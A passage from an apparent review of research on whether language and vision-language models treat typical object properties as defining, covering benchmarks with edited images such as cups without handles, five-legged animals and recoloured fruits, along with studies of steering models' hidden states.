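| Gemini-3.8-Flash (reasoning) | 3.41 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (reasoning) | 3.10 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.16 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B | 1.97 | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.49 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.24 | Narrowly not |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.24 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.17 | No |
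| OLMo-3-7B | −0.23 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.12 | No |

Seven of the twelve models pass. Size is a poor predictor of passing, since Mistral-7B passes easily and Llama-3.1-70B, ten times larger, tends in the wrong direction. The two reasoning models have the widest margins, but they are also the newest, so their success may have little to do with reasoning. With only twelve sentences of each type, a model could miss the threshold by chance, as Gemini-2.5-Flash may have done.

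Most ducks don't lay eggs, so the 69% is much too high, as are people's estimates for similar sentences. People may be swayed by how characteristic a property seems when they estimate how common it is. If models' estimates have the same bias, controlling for them removes part of the effect the test is meant to detect, and the models that failed may be slightly better than they look. Counts from real ducks and cars would make a better control.

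A clear pass is not evidence that a model can identify defining properties, because a property can be characteristic without being defining. Laying eggs is characteristic of ducks, for example, but drakes are ducks and never lay eggs. A model could rate egg-laying as highly characteristic of ducks and radios as merely common in cars, and still answer that a cup must have a handle.

### Changing a model's judgement from the inside

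Ratings show which factors correlate with a model's judgements, but not whether the model uses them. Abassy and colleagues tested this in the six smallest models (7 to 9 billion parameters). As a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. For each factor, including prevalence and characteristicness, they found the direction in which the hidden state shifts as the model's rating for that factor rises. They then asked the model whether a sentence was acceptable, and shifted the hidden state in that direction at one layer while the model processed the question.

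Pushing towards "more characteristic" raised the acceptability rating in all six models, by between 0.18 and 1.52 points for a standard-sized push. A push of the same size in a random direction moved it by 0.11 at most. Because both questions use the same scale, the direction might only stand for "answer with a higher number". Abassy and colleagues could check this because they had also asked how much each sentence overstates the facts, where a high number counts against the sentence. Pushing towards "more overstated" lowered the acceptability rating in every model, so the directions carry at least some of their intended meaning.

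The effects were smaller when Abassy and colleagues used only differences that really occur between sentences. They gave sentences with low characteristicness ratings the position of highly rated ones along the same direction, and vice versa. The effect ranged from zero in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.40 points in Qwen3-8B. It's unclear what the "characteristic" direction represents in Llama-3.1-8B. That model responded most strongly to the artificial push, but it failed the comparison of ducks and cars, and its characteristicness ratings partly repeat its estimates of prevalence. The push changed sentence ratings in all six models, but nobody tested whether it would change a decision about what an object is.

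### The raccoon and the coffeepot again

Stories about altered objects can be used to ask a model whether an object still belongs to its original category. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the two best-known stories from Keil's work with children, in which a raccoon is surgically altered to look like a skunk and a coffeepot is made into a bird feeder. GPT-4 answered that the raccoon was still a raccoon because surgery had not altered its genetic makeup, and that the coffeepot had become a bird feeder because its function had changed. Older children give the same answers. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer about the coffeepot but called the animal "both a skunk and a raccoon".

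Han and colleagues recorded a single response to each story and describe such results as little more than anecdotal. They also think these questions had probably appeared in some form in the models' training data. The raccoon story is well known in developmental psychology, so GPT-4 may have been repeating a textbook answer. A tester could reduce this problem by inventing new stories with the same structure, such as one in which somebody turns a teapot into a lamp.

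*You are what you're for* (Zhang, She and colleagues, 2023) tested stories of this kind more systematically on two older models, GPT-3 and BLOOM. In two experiments, an object's purpose and material both affected the models' answers more than its appearance did. A third experiment varied all three, and purpose mattered more than material. These results show the relative weight of the properties, not whether any of them is essential. Malt and Johnson's human judges also gave function a lot of weight, but they still accepted several objects that lacked their usual function.

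The same order of importance may not hold for images. A story states the purpose, but a model shown a picture of the finished bird feeder has to infer the purpose from the perch and the seed.

### Listing the parts of a sofa

When a model lists an object's parts, it mixes necessary parts with optional ones, as other parts lists do. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, illustrate the difference with a sofa, which can do without a footstool but hardly, they say, without a cushion. (Even this is arguable, since some sofas have padding fixed to the frame and no separate cushions.)

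GPT-4 listed 11,627 parts for 847 objects, an average of 14 per object, compared with 2 in the human-made sources that Proietti and Lenci used. They checked a sample by hand and found that 97.5% of the parts were correct. The lists included optional parts, such as a keyboard drawer for a desk. Proietti and Lenci discuss these but do not score whether a model can tell them from necessary ones. It would be easy to test this by asking the model, for each part it lists, whether something made without that part could still be a desk.

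Proietti and Lenci also tested whether the models could use their own lists. For each part a model had listed, it had to accept a statement such as "a wheel is part of a car" and reject the reverse, "a car is part of a wheel". GPT-4 got both right for 81% of its parts when the researchers phrased the test as questions, and for 75% when they gave it statements to mark true or false. So GPT-4 was more reliable at listing parts than at answering two simple questions about them. Llama-2-7b-chat, a much smaller model, failed on most of its own parts.

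GPT-4 is an old model, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Relying on one format is still a problem. Proietti and Lenci also compared the probabilities that two small Llama models assigned to the correct and reversed sentences, without asking a question. Both models gave the correct sentence the higher probability about 75% of the time, which was better than their accuracy on direct questions. A model may therefore answer wrongly because the prompt failed to draw out information it has.

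### Stating a definition and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) directly measures the gap between stating a concept and using it. A model first defines a concept. If the definition is correct, the model then answers questions that require using the concept, such as whether a particular example fits it. The *potemkin rate* is the share of those questions that the model gets wrong. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time but had high potemkin rates in every subject tested.

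Both steps took place in words. The second step can go wrong in more ways with an image. To name a cup without a handle correctly, a model has to detect that the handle is missing and give the rule "cups can lack handles" more weight than its tendency to call such objects tumblers.

Ordinary training does not force the rule a model states to match the way it names pictures. Suppose the text a model learned from often mentions cups without handles, but the captions of its training pictures nearly always call small vessels without handles tumblers. The model reduces its errors by learning from the text that cups can lack handles and from the captions to answer "tumbler". It can learn both because it rarely has to state the rule and name a picture in the same exercise. A model might also name every cup correctly but give a muddled answer to an abstract question about what cups require.

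Padmanabhan and colleagues' study is one of the few in this area to include pictures, but it tests something narrower than whether VLMs apply such rules to images, so its good results aren't evidence that they do. The researchers told a model that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had an invented property, such as a certain hormone. They then showed it a photograph of a bear and asked whether that bear had the property. Four-year-olds and adults are most willing to say yes after "all bears", less after "bears" and least after "some bears".

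A check before the experiment tested whether the models could recognise what was in the pictures. For each of 1,222 kinds of thing, each model saw five photographs and answered four questions about each photograph, one about the right kind and three about wrong kinds. The best model answered all 20 questions correctly for only 66.2% of the kinds, and the worst for 15%. The most difficult wrong kinds were those that looked similar to the right one. Only two of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, did well enough on both this check and the one about "all" and "some" to continue. The experiment used 100 kinds for which both models had answered all 20 questions correctly.

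Both models then showed the human pattern, both with the photographs and in a text-only version ("my bear"). They extended a plain statement about a kind to an individual less readily when the kind was inanimate. This suggests that the models don't treat "cups have handles" as meaning "all cups have handles". But the sentence supplied the property, and the photograph only had to show a bear. A property such as a hormone isn't visible in a photograph, and no picture showed an individual with anything missing. The study therefore shows how far a model extends a statement it has just been given about a kind, not which properties it treats as essential to that kind.

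No published study seems to test whether a model applies its own stated definition to pictures. The potemkin rate could be adapted to do this. A tester would choose kinds for which the model answers the necessity questions correctly, show it pictures with the relevant part edited out, and keep those in which it reports that the part is missing. Suppose a model says cups can lack handles, and 80 edited pictures of cups pass this check. If the model calls 24 of the 80 something other than a cup, its error rate is 30%. If it also misnames 8 of the 80 original pictures, which still show the handles, ordinary naming errors could account for 10 of those 30 percentage points. The other 20 points appear only when the handle is removed, even though the model has stated the right rule and reported the missing handle.

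## Removing a part and asking whether it is still there

To test whether a model applies its own rules to pictures, testers need pictures of objects that lack a part. Photographs of mugs without handles are rare, so testers usually erase the handle from an ordinary photograph and pair the edited version with the original.

### Making an edited pair

The original photograph has to show the handle clearly. Otherwise, a wrong answer about the edited copy could just mean that the handle was always hard to see. After erasing the handle, the tester fills in the background behind it and removes its shadow, since a leftover shadow could lead the model to report a handle. The tester must also ask about something that no longer appears anywhere in the picture. If the tester erases a bicycle's front wheel and asks whether a wheel is visible, "yes" is correct because the rear wheel is still there.

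Luo and colleagues made 452 pairs along these lines for MissingBench-Verified. They hand-picked photographs from Wikimedia Commons of ordinary objects with a recognisable function and a target part in full view. The pairs come from 175 photographs, 98 of which supplied several pairs, each with a different part removed. The parts have 387 different names, including a kettle's spout and a phone's charging port.

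Luo and colleagues removed the part with Nano Banana 2, an AI image editor, in 64% of the pairs and with a manual eraser in the rest. Most edited images had a different resolution from the original. One photograph, for example, went from 450 pixels square to 1,024. The images in a pair can therefore differ in more than the missing part, and an edit may leave traces that a model could detect.

To check that the part was really gone, three annotators looked at all 904 images in shuffled order and answered the same question as the models. They also scored each image from 1 to 5 for signs of editing. Luo and colleagues redid an edit if at least two annotators reported the same problem: they still saw the part, gave the edited image a score of 4 or more, or couldn't find the part in the original. They redid the edit for 21 pairs at least once.

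On the final set, the annotators answered "not visible" for 97.6% of the edited images and made no mistakes on the originals, taking an average of 4.3 seconds per answer. They had two advantages over the models. Edits were redone based on the annotators' own answers, so most of the images that confused them were gone. They were also told that some of the images were edited, while the models were not.

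### What nine models answered

In early October 2026, Luo and colleagues asked nine models released that year this question. They asked each model for a brief justification, followed by one of three answers. "Not visible" is the only correct answer for an edited image, and either of the other two answers is correct for an original.

| Model | Originals correct | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (correct) |
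| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 20.6% | 9.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 26.5% | 13.1% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 23.5% | 22.3% | 54.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 33.2% | 16.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 35.6% | 17.5% | 46.9% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 34.3% | 19.5% | 46.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 50.2% | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 39.2% | 18.1% | 42.7% |
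| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 57.1% | 3.3% | 39.6% |
| Human annotators | 100.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

The models found nearly all the parts in the original images, so unfamiliar part names and poor photographs can explain few of the errors. Some models often chose the "hard to see" option, which allows for uncertainty. But even if none of those answers count as errors, the models described an absent part as clearly visible in 20.6% to 57.1% of the edited images.

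The models also tended to fail on the same images. All nine were wrong about 73 of them and all nine were right about 72. If the models' errors were independent, the chance of all nine missing a particular image would be the product of their error rates, or about 0.0015, which would give less than one such image in the whole set. Something about the images must matter, though the count doesn't show what. The missing parts in the 73 may be small, or the models may be especially biased toward reporting those parts as present.

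Individual answers are less stable than these rates. When Luo and colleagues asked the question twice, no model's rate on the edited images moved by more than 4 points, but answers about whether the part was visible differed between the two runs on 5.5% to 22.6% of the images, depending on the model. A tester interested in one particular mug should therefore ask about it several times.

The wording of the prompt also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, answered "not visible" for 29.4% of the edited images. When told to act as a careful visual inspector and think step by step, it did so for 45.6%. But the share of original images in which it overlooked a part that was there also rose, from 2.9% to 7.5%.

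### Leaving the part out of the question

A presence question names the part, which might itself prompt a model to report it. Luo and colleagues therefore asked five of the nine models to list every visible part, without naming any in the question. They ran this version on a slightly larger set of 464 pairs. If the list for a mug with its handle edited out doesn't include a handle, the model passes.

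A model may leave a part off its list even when the part is visible, so the scores are corrected using the original images. Gemini 3.8 Flash omitted the removed part for 80.2% of the edited images, but it also omitted that part for 13.6% of the originals. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a corrected score of 66.6%, compared with 70.1% on the three-way question. MiMo v2.6 Pro's corrected score was 40.2%, compared with 39.6%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the largest difference, with a corrected score of 61.9% compared with 54.2%. The ranking of the five models was the same on both measures. Mentioning the part in the question therefore seems to cause few of the errors.

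### Object detectors and a detector's report

If other programs also have trouble noticing the missing parts, the models' expectations may not explain their mistakes. An open-vocabulary object detector takes an image and a word and returns boxes around whatever seems to fit the word, each with a confidence score. Luo and colleagues gave three of these detectors the name of the part and took the highest score for each image. A useful detector would give the original a high score and the edited copy a low one.

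None of the three did this well. Given a random original and a random edited image, OWLv2, the best detector, would score the original higher about 64% of the time, compared with 59% for YOLOE, 49% for Grounding DINO and 50% for guessing. At its default setting, OWLv2 reported the part in 85.8% of the originals but also in 74.1% of the edited images. YOLOE instead missed the part in most originals, finding it in only 16.6%.

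These programs don't write answers, so their errors can't come from a language model's biases. They may just be bad at finding small parts, and their failure is weak evidence about much larger models that found nearly every part in the originals. Still, it leaves open the possibility that a VLM sometimes reports a removed handle because it didn't detect the gap, rather than because it detected the gap but answered as if the handle were there. Luo and colleagues examined the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B to investigate this question.

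They also tested whether outside evidence would change the nine models' answers. They wrote a fake detector report stating that the part was "NOT DETECTED", with a confidence of 0.03. In one version, the model read the report before the question. In the other, they sent a new request containing the image, the model's earlier answer and the report, and asked the model to reconsider.

On average, the models answered "not visible" for 50.6% of the edited images without the report, 57.7% with the report first and 66.1% with the report afterwards. Kimi K2.5 changed most, from 45.1% to 75.0%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept 84.5% of its wrong answers after reading the report, and every model kept at least 43%.

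The later request also asked the model to reconsider, which could have produced the improvement by itself, so the result doesn't establish that evidence works better after a model has already answered. A more serious gap is that Luo and colleagues gave the report only with edited images, where it was true. A model that accepted any report without rechecking the image would have improved as well. Giving the same report with the original images would show how much of the change came from accepting the report unchecked. The cases where models still reported the part are easier to interpret, since those models had both the edited image and a correct report.

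### Animals with an extra leg

Models may report handles and spouts that aren't there simply because they tend to report any part they are asked about as present. Adding a part tests this explanation, because a model with that tendency should report an extra leg, while a model that relies on what animals usually have should fail to report it.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to draw 91 animals and then add a leg to each, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five had answered every question correctly on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, they were right 2.12% of the time on average, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were never right.

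The models gave the usual number of legs, two for a bird or four for a mammal, in 94.14% of all answers, which is about 96% of the wrong ones. (One passage in the paper calls 94.14% a share of the wrong answers, but the paper's definition and table show that it is a share of all answers.) The latest version adds two models released later in 2025, which did little better. GPT-5 answered correctly for 4.76% of the altered animals and Grok-4 for 2.56%.

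Vo and colleagues showed the models an original picture and its altered copy side by side and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The models still noticed the difference in only 11.76% of the pairs.

Expectation may be only part of the explanation, though. In another test, Vo and colleagues showed the models two labelled examples, one of them an animal with five legs, and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%, which suggests that it could detect the extra leg once it stopped relying on the usual count. With the same help, o4-mini gave the usual count in only 13.04% of its answers, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.18% to 8.30%, and most of its answers were now wrong in some other way.

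Models trained to mark the position of each thing they count did much better. Moondream-2B, a tiny model by current standards, answered correctly for 74.36% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B was correct 48.90% of the time overall and 90.11% of the time when it marked positions before answering. The model's own output determined which pictures were marked, so those may have been easier, but the extra legs were evidently visible enough for a model to count.

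### Counting parts in newer models

Most of the models in that study are now old. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. They generated 554 pairs of images with an AI image editor and checked them by hand. The altered copy in each pair has too many or too few of some part, such as a car with six wheels or a gecko with one leg.

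The main version of the test is multiple choice. For a parrot drawn with four legs, the options would be two, three, four and five, in random order. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people who had passed a short counting test.

On the altered images, 77% of the models' errors were the usual count, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. High accuracy on ordinary images also did not predict high accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate of the 16 models on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, while Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%.

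The models wrongly gave the usual count 64–67% of the time when a part was missing, compared with 22–36% when there was an extra one. This is a problem for tests that use cups without handles, since a model is more likely to count a part that is missing than to overlook an extra one. Together with the animal results, it also rules out a simple bias towards reporting that parts are present, because the models count too many parts when one is missing and too few when there is an extra one, and both errors move the answer towards the usual count.

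Models wrongly gave the usual count for 73% of the altered insects and other crawling creatures, but for only 9% of the altered houses. This would make sense if models have stronger expectations about properties that rarely vary, since ants differ much less in their number of legs than cottages do in their number of chimneys. But insects also have more legs to count, and accuracy fell as the numbers rose, so part of the difference may be ordinary miscounting.

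### What sets off the usual answer

The question "How many legs does this parrot have?" names the animal, so a model could answer "two" without using the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced each name with a general word, changing "parrot" to "animal" and "car" to "object". Accuracy and the share of usual answers hardly changed.

| Change to the test | Accuracy on altered images | Answers giving the usual count |
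| --- | --- | --- |
| General word instead of the object's name | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | Up 4.3 points | Down 4.8 points |
| Warning that some images are altered | Up 4.3 points | Down 4.8 points |
| Letting the model reason first (four models) | Up 3.8 points | Down 3.2 points |

Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the visual side and not from language alone. The first result shows that the question doesn't need to name the object, but not that the model's knowledge of the object came from pictures. A model may recognise a parrot in the image and then use what it learned from text about parrots, just as it would if the question had named one. The improvement from blurring fits this account, because blurring makes the parrot harder to recognise but leaves its legs countable.

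Names can still matter in some tests. When Vo and colleagues put the specific name back into their neutral questions, o4-mini's average accuracy across seven kinds of image fell by 7.09 points and Claude Sonnet 3.7's by 2.41. The largest drop was in counting chess pieces. Accuracy on the animals did not change, but it was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall.

Only the people in MissingBench-Verified knew about the editing, but this probably explains little of the gap between their scores and the models'. In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, people scored 97.5% without the warning about altered images and 97.8% with it, while models still reached only 53.8% with it.

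### Parts recited from memory

*PARTONOMY* (Blume, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a related error on unedited pictures. Models asked about an object's parts occasionally list ones they learned from text, as in "a fish must have a fin". This sounds like a statement of what fish require, but the paper mentions it only as an observation and doesn't report how often models produce such statements.

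Blume and colleagues' benchmark measures something broader. Its core set has 1,068 images of 534 kinds of object, many of them specialised, such as an agricultural plane with a spraying rig. A model has to pick the correct list of visible parts from five options. Blume and colleagues made the wrong lists by adding, removing or swapping parts, favouring parts that often occur together, so an aeroplane's wrong lists contain parts of other aeroplanes. Three existing models, all now old, picked the right list between 21.9% and 48.6% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

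A model that relied on memory would probably accept these wrong lists, because they contain parts that such objects often have. A model that couldn't tell a spraying rig from landing gear would probably accept them too. The tester can't distinguish between these explanations without a second picture in which the part is present.

### Assuming a part and requiring it

The edited pairs and the counting tests together are good evidence that models often fill in what an object of that kind usually has. Treating a usual feature as a requirement is a different error, and people can make the first without the second. Vo and colleagues showed the altered animals to 78 volunteers for short, fixed times. With two seconds to look, the volunteers counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time. With a fifth of a second, they were right only half the time and gave the usual number 34% of the time. Hurried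 volunteers who said a five-legged dog had four legs were filling in the number from experience. Their answers are no reason to think they would deny that it was a dog.

Some invented numbers show how prevalence alone could produce the error. Suppose one photographed mug in 1,000 has no handle. Suppose also that a model gets the impression "no handle" from 98% of the mugs without one, but also from 2% of the mugs that have one. The probability that the handle is really missing, given that impression, is

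(0.001 × 0.98) / (0.001 × 0.98 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 5%.

A model that combined the visual evidence with how often mugs have handles would answer that the handle is there, and on ordinary photographs it would usually be right. If it failed to detect only one real handle in 10,000, the same calculation would give about a 91% chance that the handle is missing, and its answer would change. A model that assigned 100% probability both to every mug having a handle and to this object being a mug would never change its answer, however clear the picture was. Both models fail the test when the picture leaves a little doubt, although only the second treats a handle as necessary for a mug.

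The next table compares four imaginary models looking at a picture of a cup whose handle the tester has erased.

| Model | Is a handle visible? | What is this? | Could a cup lack a handle? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects a handle and overlooks the gap | Yes | A cup | Yes |
| Requires a handle and overlooks the gap | Yes | A cup | No |
| Notices the gap and doesn't require a handle | No | A cup | Yes |
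| Notices the gap and requires a handle | No | A bowl | No |

The presence question sorts the models by whether they can see that the handle is missing. The first model fails it despite knowing that a cup doesn't need a handle, while the last passes despite wrongly treating a handle as required. A high score on MissingBench-Verified is therefore no evidence that a model knows handles are optional.

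These studies are also limited by how they chose the parts. Luo and colleagues chose parts that the object needs in order to work, Alzahrani and colleagues chose familiar things with a well-known number of some part, and Blume and colleagues kept parts that are visible and commonly found on the object. None of these rules depends on whether the object could lack the part and keep its name. A cottage with three chimneys is still a cottage, but a Japanese flag with two red circles, another of Alzahrani and colleagues' images, is arguably no longer a Japanese flag. This doesn't affect the counting question, since the correct answer is two circles whether or not it is still a Japanese flag.

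Vo and colleagues reasonably prefer counting questions because each has one right answer. They criticise an earlier benchmark that showed a horse with humps and asked which animal in the image stores fat in its humps, because such a horse "arguably ceases to be a 'horse'". But a test of defining properties needs some of the cases that counting questions avoid, and judges to decide which of those cases have a clear answer.

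A tester could still use the existing pairs in MissingBench-Verified by asking judges whether each object would keep its name without the missing part, then comparing the models' answers for defining and incidental parts that are about equally common. If a model reported absent parts equally often in both groups, there would be no sign that it treats them differently. A difference would be harder to interpret, because an object without a defining part may be hard to recognise, and a model that doesn't recognise a kettle has less reason to expect a spout. Testing for the hollow of a cup would need new pictures, because a tester has to fill in a hollow rather than erase it.

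## Changing a property and asking what the object is

A tester can change one property of an object and ask the model what the object is, to see whether the model still counts it as the same kind of thing. The object should keep its name if the property is incidental and lose it if the property is defining.

| Picture | What people would call it | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cup with its handle edited out | A cup | False requirement, if the model calls it something else |
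| A blue mango | A mango | False requirement, if the model calls it something else |
| A solid lump of china with a cup's outline, seen from above | An ornament or a paperweight | Missed requirement, if the model calls it a cup |
| A dog-shaped wooden toy | A toy dog | Missed requirement, if the model takes it for a real dog |

Most published tests use pictures like the first two, which have a clear right answer, whereas a solid china cup has no settled name. They are also easier to make, at least when the change is to colour. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 88.9% of the generated images with an altered colour passed the checks, compared with 36.4% of those with an altered count. The altered images that Alzahrani and colleagues made for counting, such as the car with six wheels, would also suit a naming test.

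### Blue mangoes and red kumquats

In *NEMO*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could still name fruits in the wrong colour. They collected ten photographs of each of 45 fruits from the internet and used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make ten more images of each fruit in an unusual colour, for a total of 900 images. They checked by hand that people could still recognise the altered fruits. GPT-4o suggested the colours, but a few aren't unusual, such as light green for apples and gold for raspberries.

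They asked three questions about each image. The first was the open question "What is the object in this image?" The second offered four names, one of them correct. The third offered three wrong names and the option "all other options are incorrect". The table shows accuracy on the original fruits, then on the altered ones.

| | Open question | Four names | Right name missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
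| GPT-4o | 90.9% → 56.2% | 99.3% → 77.6% | 84.2% → 73.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% → 62.2% | 99.2% → 83.6% | 68.3% → 39.1% |
| InternVL2-26B | 79.3% → 53.3% | 96.0% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 15.0% |
| Two human volunteers | 96.6% → 87.3% | 98.7% → 88.3% | 98.8% → 91.8% |

All 26 models did worse on the altered fruits, by 16 to 29 percentage points when averaged over the three questions. The models were current as of October 2024. Scores for newer models are hard to find, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

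Some models called a deep red kumquat a tomato and a pink mandarin an apple. Others answered "fruit", which counts as an error on the open question even though it is true. Offering four names removes this problem, and GPT-4o's drop shrinks from 34.7 points to 21.7. The third question is harder to interpret, since a model could reject all three wrong names either because it recognised a blue mango or because it could not identify the object.

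The altered fruits were generated images, not edited versions of the original photographs. To see how much this mattered, Li and colleagues also generated fruits in their normal colours. Average accuracy on these was only about 5 points lower than on the photographs, so most of the drop is attributable to the change in colour.

### Why a wrong name may not be a false requirement

An incidental change can lead a model to name an object differently simply because another kind now fits better. Suppose a kumquat is recoloured red, and its shape and skin favour "kumquat" over "tomato" by 50 to 1. If tomatoes appear in 20 times as many photographs and are 900 times as likely to be red, the odds are 20 × 900 / 50, or 360 to 1, that the fruit is a tomato. A model can answer "tomato" on these grounds without having a rule that kumquats must be orange. The human volunteers also lost about 9 points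 on the open question, presumably for similar reasons.

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test on animals that supports this explanation. They generated 218 images of 42 kinds of animal in colours such as neon pink. GPT-4o's accuracy on the open question fell from 78.4% to 71.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 79.8% to 72.9%. Both drops are about 7 points, compared with 34.7 and 24.2 points for the same models on fruit. If the models generally treated an object's usual colour as a requirement, they should have misidentified pink elephants about as often as pink mandarins. More likely, an elephant's outline is enough to identify it, while many fruits are small and round and differ mainly in colour.

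The results for shape are less consistent. On 260 images of fruits in shapes such as hexagons and doughnuts, GPT-4o's accuracy on the open question was 61.5%, about 27 points lower than on the same fruits in their normal shapes. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost less than 8 points. (The altered shapes included a star-shaped carambola, which is also known as a star fruit.)

A tester could use a follow-up question to find out whether a model treats a property as a cue or a requirement. After a model calls the red kumquat a tomato, the tester asks whether the object could be a kumquat that someone has dyed. If the model answers yes, it was probably using colour as a cue. If it answers no, the tester should also ask about a kumquat in its normal colour, because the model may not recognise kumquats at all.

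The altered fruits also raise the question of whether the information needed to name them reaches the model. Li and colleagues took the image encoders from several open models and had each choose among the four names by similarity, as CLIP does. The encoder alone was usually more accurate than the full model that contained it, which suggests that the visual information was there and the full model used it poorly. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the full models, because the wrong names came mostly from mistakes that GPT-4o and four other multimodal models had made on the open question. Such models already tended to confuse these names with the right one.

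### Purple lions and burning ice

A newer benchmark, ContraSense, covers many more kinds of object and change. Lin, Su and colleagues introduced it in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (November 2026). GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of odd scenes, such as a purple lion, a floating piano or a burning ice cube, and six multiple-choice questions about each. An image generator then produced the pictures. Five people removed mismatched images and corrected questions that gave away their own answers, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger".

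The final set has 4,698 questions, six about each of 783 images. (One passage gives 4,698 as the number of images, but the reported percentages fit 783.) The main score counts an image as correct only if the model answers all six questions correctly. GPT-4.1 had the highest score, 60.03%, compared with 96.04% for people. This measure is strict enough that a model that answered 92% of individual questions correctly, with its errors spread at random, would get all six right on only about 61% of the images.

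The other seven models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B (54.02%), GPT-4o (52.11%), Gemini 1.5 Pro (51.98%), Gemini 2.0 Flash (47.13%), Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (37.55%), LLaVA-NeXT-8B (36.91%) and DeepSeek-VL-7B (35.89%). All eight were well out of date when the results appeared, so the 36-point gap between the best model and people may not hold for models from late 2026.

GPT-4.1 scored between 58.9% and 62.3% on physical impossibilities and odd settings, attributes and sizes, but only 45.5% on odd functions or states, such as someone using a banana as a phone. The last figure is less certain because it seems to come from only about 110 images.

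To compare question types, Lin and colleagues selected questions that ask directly about whatever is odd in the picture. Each has five options, so random guessing would give an average accuracy of 20%.

| Question | GPT-4.1 | Best of the other seven models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What kind of object is it? | 46.0% | 47.6% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| What colour is it? | 35.0% | 46.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| How many are there? | 41.7% | 56.3% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
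| Is the object counterintuitive? | 30.9% | 46.4% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| How are the two objects related? | 45.7% | 60.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) |
| Which description captures the oddity? | 71.6% | 66.1% (GPT-4o) |

The first row shows the naming test, where even the best model got fewer than half the questions right. Judging by the percentages, there were only 63 questions, so the margin of error is about 12 points either way. GPT-4.1 was ahead only on the last question, where it may have had an advantage because it wrote the original descriptions and questions.

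The format probably caused some of the errors. Most of the models chose options A and C too often and option E too rarely, and the scoring program recorded an A whenever it found no letter in the answer.

Lin and colleagues also made ordinary scenes for comparison, and GPT-4.1 got all six questions right for 86.1% of them. But when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still answered more than 95% of the common-sense questions about these scenes correctly, on average. The gap in scores between the two kinds of scene is therefore partly due to how easy the ordinary ones are to guess.

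Like the test with fruits, ContraSense mostly changes incidental properties. A floating piano, for example, is still a piano. The test can therefore reveal when a model treats an incidental property as defining, but it can reveal few cases where a model overlooks a defining one.

### Measuring the effect of a single attribute

The name a model gives either changes or stays the same, so comparing names can miss smaller effects. A model might still answer "dog" when the ears are hidden, but with much less confidence. Researchers can measure that drop with classifiers that give a probability for each class.

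*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, such as dog, bird, ship and truck. Paid workers recorded which of 18 attributes, including floppy ears, wings and wheels, appear in each photograph, and outlined each attribute they found. A tester can use the outlines to remove an attribute from a photograph or insert it into another, then compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the change.

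Painting over part of a picture also damages it, so the tester needs a control. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 for the original photograph and 0.70 after the tester covers the ears. If covering an equally large patch of the dog's back gives 0.90, the damage explains about 0.05 of the drop, and the loss of the ears explains the other 0.20 or so.

That would show that the classifier uses floppy ears to recognise dogs, which is sensible even though many dogs don't have them. Moayeri and colleagues chose attributes that people might mention when telling the classes apart, and a simple classifier given the 18 attribute labels but no pictures named the right class 93.3% of the time. The attributes are therefore very informative together, but few of them are defining. The most useful cue can even lie outside the object, since noise in the background often disrupted ship recognition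 more than noise on the ship did.

### Naming an object from its description

With CLIP-type models, the tester writes the captions and so can replace an object's name with a description of its properties. If CLIP recognised a bird by those properties, it should still pick the right species without the name.

In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) tried this with descriptions from a language model. The table shows the accuracy of the largest CLIP model they tested.

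| Pictures | Name only | Name and description | Description without the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bird species | 62.6% | 64.0% | 19.8% |
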